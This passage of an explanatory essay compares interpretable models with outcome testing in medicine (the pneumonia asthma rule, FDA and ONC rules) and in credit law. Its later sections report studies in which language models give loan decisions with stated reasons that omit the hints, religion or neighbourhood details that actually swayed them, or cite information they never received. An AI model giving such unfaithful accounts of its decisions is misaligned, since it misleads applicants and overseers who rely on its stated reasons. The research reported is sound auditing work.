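The tests calculated what would happen if applicants followed the advice, but did not measure whether they would follow it. Some borrowers do act on what they believe lenders reward. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the five most common reasons for saving money in digital accounts. Those savings can help the borrower repay, even if a lender might call this gaming the score.

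## Medicine: a pneumonia model and the case for and against explanations

One of the best-known arguments for interpretable models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Home treatment is cheaper and usually more comfortable. It is also safer for low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

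### The asthma rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Each record had 46 inputs, such as age, breathing rate and blood test results. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Among the roughly 30% of test patients that each model rated safest, about 1,300 people, fewer than 20 had died. The eight models' error rates differed by no more than one percentage point.

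*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate of these models, measured by AUC. They scored 0.86 on another set of pneumonia records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients. But the researchers had also tried a method that produces readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

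Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched a real pattern in the records. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else was wrong with them. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive treatment, and a network could then have recommended sending them home. The researchers went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

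### Accurate about the past, wrong for the decision

Suppose a hospital has treated 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma in intensive care, and 5% of them died. Without intensive care, 20% would have died. A model trained on these records estimates such patients' risk of death at 5%, and it will pass any test on similar records. If the hospital then uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, about 200 of the next 1,000 such patients will die instead of 50. A model that correctly put their risk without intensive care at 20% would look worse in the test, because it would predict 200 deaths where only 50 occurred.

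The AUC has the same weakness, since it measures how well a model ranks patients by how they fared after treatment. To decide whom to admit, a doctor needs to know how patients would fare without treatment.

Cooper and colleagues knew of the general problem and stated their assumption that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to hospital or home would have given the ideal data, but they considered this unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. People could therefore know without reading a model that the assumption might fail, but the readable rule showed for which patients it did.

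The records also contained each patient's most abnormal results from the first 48 hours in hospital, but a doctor deciding whether to admit someone doesn't have these yet. The models may therefore have looked more accurate than they would have been in an emergency department.

### Correcting the model on a plot

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 14,199 patients using a generalised additive model that also had terms for ten pairs of inputs, much like an explainable boosting machine. They also tested the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days of going home.

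| Model | Interpretable | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (a boosting method) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table doesn't include the neural networks from the 1990s, but a lead of 0.02 over logistic regression would put them at about 0.86, the same as the additive model with pairs. Hospitals would therefore have lost almost no accuracy by using a model that doctors could read. Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from the shape of its curves. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had chosen, such as ages 69 to 72, and the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it was limited to the same ranges.

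The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see this on its plot and change it. Suppose a patient's other inputs give her a 10% risk of death, which is −2.2 in log odds, and the asthma term subtracts 0.3. Her estimated risk falls to 7.6%. If doctors set the asthma term to zero, the estimate returns to 10%, and if they set it to +0.5, it rises to about 15%. Neither edit changes the other terms. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes setting the term to zero and calls this edit conservative, because asthma patients arguably have an above-average risk.

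The plots also revealed problems that the original researchers had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death too, perhaps because these patients also got earlier or more intensive care. Editing only the asthma term would leave those patterns in the model.

Black-box models can have the same faults without anyone noticing. *GAM Changer* (2021) compares three models trained on the pneumonia data: an additive model (AUC 0.853), XGBoost (0.850) and a random forest (0.845). In the additive model, the estimated risk of death jumps by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87. The two black-box models have a similar pattern, but it is harder to detect. A doctor can use the paper's software to replace the jump with a gradual rise from 81 to 87.

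It is less clear than with asthma whether the doctor should do so. Caruana and colleagues suggest that hospitals may treat people over 85 differently, or that the jump may be an artefact of the model. Someone editing a model could remove a true pattern because it looks odd, so an independent person should check the edits.

Even an additive model can become too large to read. The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by their effect on each patient. The model estimated a 93% risk of readmission for one patient, mainly because of 40 past hospital stays, 19 of them in the last year. A doctor can check such a list quickly, but a fault like the asthma pattern could remain among the thousands of terms that nobody has looked at.

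### The case for testing instead of explaining

Critics of explanation requirements draw a different lesson from the pneumonia study. They argue that the neural networks correctly predicted who would die under the usual treatment. A hospital could have used such predictions to find patients who needed more care than they were getting. The mistake was to use them for deciding whom to send home, and the remedy is to approve a model only for uses in which it has been shown to work. If the records had included each patient's treatment, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. (This would work only if some asthma patients had not received intensive care, since otherwise the model would have nothing to compare.)

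The critics also point out that medicine has never required explanations for everything that works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Clinicians often can't fully explain their own judgements either, such as how a patient's other illnesses will affect a treatment.

Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. More of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

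On this view, a rule that favours interpretable models can lead to deaths. If a black box finds 90 of 100 tumours on a set of scans and the best interpretable model finds 85, a hospital that insists on the interpretable model misses five more tumours. People may also mistake correlations in an interpretable model for causes. A doctor who sees that patients without a certain blood test die less often might conclude that the test is harmful, when the actual reason is that doctors don't order it for patients who look healthy.

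This argument is strong when a model has been through something like a drug trial, which measures what happens to patients. But developers usually test models on old records, and the pneumonia networks did well on that kind of test. Cooper and colleagues proposed a trial in which randomly chosen doctors would have a model's advice when deciding where to treat patients. If their patients did at least as well as other doctors' patients, and more of them were treated at home, that would be good evidence for the model.

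Even a good trial can miss harm to a small group. Suppose the model is used for 2,000 patients in a trial, and 60 of them have asthma. If the model sends all 60 home and their risk of death rises from 5% to 20%, about nine more people die. At a death rate of 11%, about 220 of the 2,000 patients would die anyway, and chance alone often moves that total by 14 or more. Someone who had read the asthma rule would have known to check those 60 patients, or would have corrected the model before the trial began.

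### Whether explanations help clinicians

The pneumonia researchers used a readable rule to check models before anyone relied on them, whereas a doctor has to decide about one patient. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current explanations of individual cases falsely reassure doctors, and that thorough testing is a better safeguard.

For example, a black-box model might label a chest X-ray as pneumonia and produce a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the result. If the map colours part of the lung, the doctor may assume that the model detected the cloudy patch she would have looked for. But the map shows only where the evidence was, and the model may have responded to something else in the same place, such as the edge of a medical device.

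Babic and colleagues similarly argue that post hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding", which leaves them with the false impression that they understand the black box better, in an article summarised in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Neither this objection nor the one about heat maps applies to an additive model, because its curves produce the estimate. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations against such criticism in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, but acknowledge that some experts doubt whether the methods are reliable enough for guidelines and standards.

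The two sides partly agree. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, concludes that explanations should be used to audit and monitor AI systems and catch their flaws and biases. The pneumonia researchers had used explanations this way when they caught the asthma rule.

Tests of heat maps have been discouraging. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes a 2022 study that compared seven widely used methods with human experts at locating signs of ten common conditions on chest X-rays. The experts were more accurate.

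*Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* studied a model that infers a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Physicians who examined the heat maps couldn't name any medically meaningful part of the signal that the model consistently responded to. They also found it hard to understand how the maps were made. The test was demanding because doctors don't know how to tell a patient's sex from an ECG, so they had nothing to compare the maps with.

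These studies tested whether heat maps are accurate or understandable, not whether doctors who see them catch more of a model's errors. There is little direct evidence on that. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, finds that few prospective studies have tested whether explanations improve clinicians' diagnoses or reduce errors. Researchers mostly use technical measures, such as faithfulness to the model, which have no direct link to an explanation's usefulness in a clinic.

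Future experiments need to report results for correct and incorrect advice separately. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, doctors follow its correct advice 80 times and reject its wrong advice 5 times, so they get 85 cases right. With explanations, they trust the model more, following its correct advice 88 times and rejecting its wrong advice twice, so they get 90 cases right. Their overall accuracy improves, but they catch 2 of the model's 10 errors instead of 5.

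### The FDA's test of independent review

US law gives makers of medical software a reason to explain it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals such as ECG traces
- it works with ordinary medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines
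- it supports a health professional's decision with recommendations
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out how software can meet the fourth condition. The maker should identify the inputs and describe in plain language how it developed the algorithm, what data it used and how well the algorithm performed in clinical studies. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data. These recommendations apply however complex or secret the algorithm is. The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't require an interpretable model.

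In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinics reads a patient's record and latest mammogram report and suggests follow-up options. The software fails the fourth condition because the clinician can't tell which information it considers, whether the test data were independent and representative, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The FDA therefore wants an explanation of each recommendation and evidence from testing.

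Software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition because the clinician has no time to review the basis for its recommendation and is more likely to follow it uncritically. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if its formula is simple. A model that helped an emergency doctor decide whether to admit someone with pneumonia might also be a device, even if its curves were readable.

The FDA issued the current guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and made a minor correction on 29 January. The 2022 version required exempt software to offer more than one recommendation, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy can now also cover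 software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from factors such as blood pressure and smoking, but not software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

Cooley criticises the FDA for citing only one 2004 article, from an aeronautics institute, as evidence on automation bias, and notes that doctors constantly make urgent decisions. The criticism is fair but incomplete, because urgent decisions leave doctors less time to check a recommendation.

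A maker that can't explain its software well enough may still sell it if it meets the requirements for medical devices, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. A US lender, by contrast, must give its reasons for refusing credit however accurate its model is.

### Model cards in health records

Hospitals also run predictive models inside their electronic health record systems. A separate federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies that software. Since January 2025, developers of certified software with a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about the tool, a set often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs.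 The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls this the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records.

The requirement is about to end. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on 28 October 2026, cuts back the office's certification programme. It takes effect on 27 December, except for some parts that follow on 1 January 2027. ONC first proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, but Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that it scaled back the plan significantly, and the final rule removes 14. Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule still drops the model cards. Nonalgorithmic adds that developers will no longer have to manage the risks of these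 tools.

ONC said in its proposal that the criteria it wanted to cut were already standard in the industry, duplicated other rules or impeded innovation. The California Attorney General (2026) had defended the cards in a February letter, comparing them to a nutrition label.

A model card mostly describes how the developer built and tested the tool, which is what people who prefer testing to explanation need to see. It doesn't explain why a patient got a particular score. A card for the pneumonia networks would have shown that the training data came only from patients treated in hospital, and a careful reader might have asked what would happen to patients sent home. Hospitals can still ask for this information when they buy software, but a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to get it.

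### Why credit law cannot rely on trials

A trial can show that a treatment works even if nobody knows why. Lenders can learn from this approach, because their records can mislead a model as the hospitals' records did. Suppose loan officers approved people with a recent bankruptcy only if a wealthy relative guaranteed the loan, and the records omit the guarantees. If few of these borrowers defaulted, a model trained on the records would learn that bankruptcy lowers risk. A lender that relied on the model would approve recently bankrupt applicants who have no guarantor.

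A test on other past loans wouldn't reveal the mistake. A lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas a hospital can find out what happened to patients it sent home. The lender could run a trial of its own by approving, say, 500 randomly chosen applicants whom the model would refuse. If the model estimates their average risk at 20% and only 50 of them default instead of 100, it is too strict. The lender would lose money on the defaults and might wait years for the result, by which time the economy may have changed.

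Such a trial could support a lender's claim that its model is accurate, but could not replace the reasons the law requires. Trials measure average performance, and a model that does very well on average can still refuse an applicant because of an error in her file. She can correct the error only if she learns which entry counted against her. A doctor can also re-examine a patient when a prediction looks wrong, while an automated lender may never look at an application again.

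A trial also needs an outcome that everyone wants. Patients and doctors both want the patient to survive, so they can usually agree on what counts as success. But a lender might judge a model by its profit, and the most profitable model may refuse reliable people who want small loans, because small loans earn little.

Finally, credit law forbids lenders from using some factors, however well they predict repayment. The scores behind the Finnish loan refusal might well have passed a trial, but the trial would not have shown that they depended on sex and mother tongue.

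## Language models that state their own reasons

A lender that has to give reasons could ask a large language model for them. This is a neural network trained to predict and write text, and it can read an applicant's payslips, bank statements and credit report, recommend refusing the loan, and write a clear paragraph about why. With gradient-boosted trees, the lender needs a separate method, such as SHAP, to get an explanation.

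A language model's explanation of its decision comes from the same black box as the decision. The model writes text that its training makes likely given the case file and the decision, so it is likely to give a sensible-sounding reason whether or not that reason influenced the decision. Many models write out their reasoning before they decide, which helps somewhat because the decision then depends partly on that reasoning. But the decision also depends directly on the file, so a postcode can sway it without appearing in the reasoning.

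A language model might refuse a loan applicant and give as its reason that her debts take up 43% of her income. If the lender then changes only the postcode in her file, the model might approve her and write that 43% is manageable. Both explanations state her debts correctly, but neither mentions the postcode, which changed the decision.

A US lender could not send her the first paragraph as its reasons, because the commentary on Regulation B requires it to name factors it actually considered and to include every principal one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats this as a legal requirement for faithful explanations, and notes that a lender could otherwise disclose a harmless reason when the real one was a protected characteristic. This duty matters more because SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and the OCC's framework for examiners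 adds no requirements.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers test faithfulness by changing something in the input and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to pick A on new questions too, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. It added hints to questions, and when a hint changed a model's answer, the model mentioned the hint less than half the time.

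In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, which are much closer to real loan files than multiple-choice questions are. They had another language model suggest details that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's religion or the tone of the application, and write two versions of each application that differed only in one such detail. The researchers counted how often the decision changed and whether the reasoning gave the detail as a justification. They called the influence unverbalised if the reasoning did so in no more than 30% of the changed decisions and the changes clearly favoured one version.

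Such influences appeared in all seven models and moved approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 points more often when a sentence gave them a minority religion instead of a majority one, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as less important than the applicant's strengths in the other.

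Most of these effects favoured women or minorities, but that would not make them lawful, since ECOA forbids discrimination based on sex or religion in either direction. The effects are also too small for a loan officer reading files one at a time to notice. A 3.7-point difference amounts to 37 in every 1,000 otherwise identical applicants.

The best models available in December 2026 are well ahead of the ones tested and may do better. But training a model to reason may not be enough. Arcuschin and colleagues compared a reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same family and found the same number of unstated influences in both.

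### Reasons for refusing a mortgage

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons language models gave for refusing mortgage applications. They took 8,373 applications that lenders had refused, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They gave each application to four small language models twice, once as recorded and once with the neighbourhood figures replaced by those of a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same. A model that refused an application had to choose its reasons from the nine standard ones that US mortgage lenders report.

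Three of the four models refused the original version clearly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where one model refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the versions with a white neighbourhood. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate, so testing its decisions alone would have shown hardly any difference. But when it refused both versions of an application from those neighbourhoods, it gave "Other", which an applicant can't correct or contest, as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions.

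A model tuned for finance cited credit history in roughly half of its refusals for some groups, and more often for the minority neighbourhoods, although the researchers had given it no information about anyone's credit history. This is a clearer failure than leaving out a real reason, because the model can't have used information it never received.

Instructing the models to be fair didn't reliably help. Telling one model to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap in refusals from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it that it was a fair lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1 points. Across the four models, the instructions also made "Other" more common for minority neighbourhoods.

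The models were not given a credit score or employment history, which may have led them to rely more on the neighbourhood. They were also far smaller than the models a large bank would probably use. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a bank's system would fail, but they support testing a model's stated reasons as well as its decisions.

### Comparing stated and measured influence

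A lender can also apply SHAP to the language model itself, treating it as a function from a loan file to a probability. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* for three small models, using loans from LendingClub, an online lender. They also asked each model how each factor affected repayment. Gemma-2-9B's answer was that a higher ratio of debt to income made repayment less likely, but according to its SHAP values, high ratios raised its estimated probability of repayment.

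The same group extended the comparison to four models and three financial datasets in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025). The models could label a factor's effect positive, negative or neutral, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Their answers matched the measured direction for 25% to 57% of factors, depending on the model and the wording of the question.

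This evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers asked about each factor in general, without showing the model a case. The answers may therefore reflect what the model had read about finance rather than an attempt to explain a decision. The researchers suspect this too, since names like "profit" or "liabilities" already suggest an answer. The measured direction of each factor's effect is also rough, because a factor can raise one applicant's risk and lower another's.

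SHAP takes a lot of computation here too. With 21 inputs, even the efficient version the group used needs about 440 calls to the language model for each applicant. A lender that refuses 30,000 people would need about 13 million calls to explain those refusals.

### Worse predictions from the same table

Language models don't seem to predict default from tabular data much better than other models do, so accuracy probably doesn't give lenders a case for working around these problems. In the LendingClub test, the three language models had AUCs of 0.61 to 0.67, compared with 0.73 for gradient-boosted trees. However, the trees were trained on more than 300,000 past loans, while the language models were given none.

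In *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, Datta and Prahallad (2026) showed 12 past credit card customers, half of whom had defaulted, to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. They compared it with models trained on 24,000 customers. The last column below converts each AUC into defaults for the lender in the earlier example, which approves 70,000 of 100,000 applicants.

| Model | AUC | Defaults among approved loans |
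|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.719 | 2,010 |
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, given the random forest's estimate | 0.782 | 1,510 |
| Random forest | 0.790 | 1,450 |

On its own, the language model did slightly worse than logistic regression, which a person can read. When also given the random forest's estimate, it nearly matched the forest. Datta and Prahallad recommend this combination because it caught 49% of defaulters, while the forest caught 37%. But the forest flagged only 12% of customers as likely to default, and a lender can catch more defaulters by lowering the forest's threshold. The combination also makes the decision harder to explain. SHAP values for the forest would explain only one of the language model's inputs, and the language model could still depart from the forest's estimate for reasons it doesn't state.

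*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that a simple prompt to a GPT model predicted loan outcomes less well than XGBoost, although XGBoost itself had an AUC of only 0.643. *LendNova* (2026) describes a language model built for credit whose AUC, after improvements over six versions, was still 3.63% below the industry baseline.

These comparisons mostly leave out reading free text, which is what language models do best. Datta and Prahallad gave theirs the same columns of figures as the forest, and note that free text might have added information the forest lacked. For example, the table has no column for a letter explaining that an applicant missed payments during a hospital stay.

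### Looking inside the model

Since a model's own account can't be trusted, researchers have tried to read its reasons from the activity inside the network. This is difficult because nobody really knows how large language models work internally, according to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's collection of its research on the subject. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes one approach, which is to put the model's computation into words to detect stated reasoning that doesn't match it.

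For a lender, a tool that did this might show that the network represented an applicant as an immigrant while its written reasons mentioned only her debts. That would be a good reason to look more closely, but it wouldn't prove that the decision depended on her origin, since a model can represent a fact without using it. Testing this requires suppressing the representation and checking whether the decision changes. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work on hiring that found that internal representations of demographic traits cause biases like the ones they measured.

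A translation of a model's internal activity may also be unfaithful. And a bank that rents a model from a supplier usually can't see that activity.

In October 2025 Anthropic reported evidence that language models have a limited ability to introspect on their internal states. This gives some hope that developers could train models to report their reasons more faithfully, but the evidence comes from experiments, and a lender cannot yet rely on this ability to explain every refusal.

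### Using the language model only to word the reasons

For now, a lender can use a language model and stay within the law by keeping it out of the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observed in September 2025 that financial firms used AI mostly to make internal work more productive and were cautious about critical uses. *CredWise* (2026), a proposed credit-risk assessment system, has a separate prediction model within a workflow of AI agents.

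In the simplest version, a scorecard or boosted trees make the decision, SHAP or subtraction gives the main factors, and the language model turns them into readable sentences. This does not reduce accuracy, because the scoring model stays the same.

The language model must be given the factors behind a decision rather than guess them. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models the details of 500 loans and another model's estimates of the default risk, and asked for the four factors that mattered most to each estimate. On average, the language models named 6% to 23% of the correct factors. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would have found 17% of them on average. With two worked examples, the language models named 18% to 52%.

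Geng and colleagues supplied the ranking and asked the models only to return it, which is much easier than writing about it. The models made one error in 3,000 outputs, changing "delinquencies in past 2 years" to "past 2 months". On a real notice, that error could have led an applicant to look for the wrong missed payment.

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the top three SHAP factors for each of 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, jobs and education, and checked whether the models' text stated the direction of each factor correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 98.6% of the time, GPT-4.1 94.4% and GPT-4o mini 71.2%.

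Most errors presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason against her. In an old German credit dataset, having no checking account counterintuitively lowered the estimated risk, but GPT-4o mini always reported that it raised the risk. The language models tended to fail where the scoring model had learned something surprising, and those are the cases a validator most needs to see. A language model describing the pneumonia model might have written that asthma raised a patient's risk. Asthma does raise the risk, but the model had learned the opposite, and nobody would have found the fault.

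Such errors can affect some groups more than others. In a dataset of Saudi employees, one to five years of experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini's explanations reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had experience in that range, so the model described the most important factor correctly for 37% of women and 70% of men. The two most accurate models showed no such gaps.

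A lender can prevent many of these errors by giving the language model only the factors that raised the applicant's risk. Van den Bulck and colleagues ranked factors by size regardless of direction, as the weaker SHAP tools in FinRegLab's tests did. In a third of the cases about students, all three factors were favourable, and two of the models then invented problems.

A lender can also check a language model's explanation before sending it. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe an applicant with an income of $92,000 who asked to borrow $92,000. The size of the loan was by far the largest contributor to her estimated default risk of 94%. A small language model omitted it and attributed the risk to her age, income and plans for the money, all of which had lowered the estimate. This single case doesn't establish a failure rate, but three simple checks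 would have caught the error: whether every factor in the text is on the list supplied to the model, whether the text correctly states if each factor raised or lowered the risk, and whether it includes the largest factor. If a text fails, Pratama and Tseng suggest sending a standard template instead. A cautious lender might prefer to send the template every time, since US law accepts short standard phrases if they are accurate and specific enough.

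Even an explanation that passes these checks can mislead someone about what to do next. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals under fixed rules, including those for US public housing. One family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone barred them. A model told them only about the assets, so they could have reduced their assets, reapplied and been refused again. Among explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% left the person in this position. The best models avoided this in 92% to 99% of refusals with several possible reasons, and asking for every rule that applied helped the weaker models. Lenders with fixed rules, such as a minimum income and a maximum debt ratio, face the same problem.

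Finally, a language model's explanation can only be as good as the factors it is based on. If the lender chose an odd comparison group for its SHAP values, the language model will explain the result just as fluently.

### Using the language model only to extract facts

The other way to keep a language model out of the decision is to use it only to extract data for the scoring model. The language model reads the documents and fills in fields, such as monthly income or days overdrawn, and a scorecard turns the fields into points. The lender can then calculate the reasons for its decision exactly by subtracting points, and a validator can inspect every step after the extraction.

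The lender loses roughly the difference in accuracy between the scorecard and the best black box, plus any accuracy it could have gained from information in the documents that no field records. It may also gain accuracy compared with its old scorecard, because it can now use facts that were too expensive for staff to collect. It is unclear which effect is larger, and this probably varies by type of loan.

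Extraction errors are the obvious danger. If the model fills in ten fields and gets each right 99% of the time, about one file in ten contains a mistake. If it reads an applicant's monthly income of 4,200 euros as 2,400, the notice will say that her income was too low, which accurately describes how the scorecard treated the wrong figure. She can easily correct the mistake if the notice includes the figure, but US law doesn't require that. The lender should keep the passage each value came from so that staff can check it when she complains.

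A field that calls for judgement is riskier. If the scorecard gives 20 points for "stable employment" and the language model decides who has it, the model can mark down cleaners or people with foreign names, and the notice will say only that the applicant's employment was not stable enough. One input to a seemingly interpretable scorecard then comes from a black box. A lender can reduce this risk by asking only for facts that a person could check in the documents, such as the date a job began. It can also use the same test as Arcuschin and colleagues, changing the name on a set of files and checking that every extracted value stays the same.
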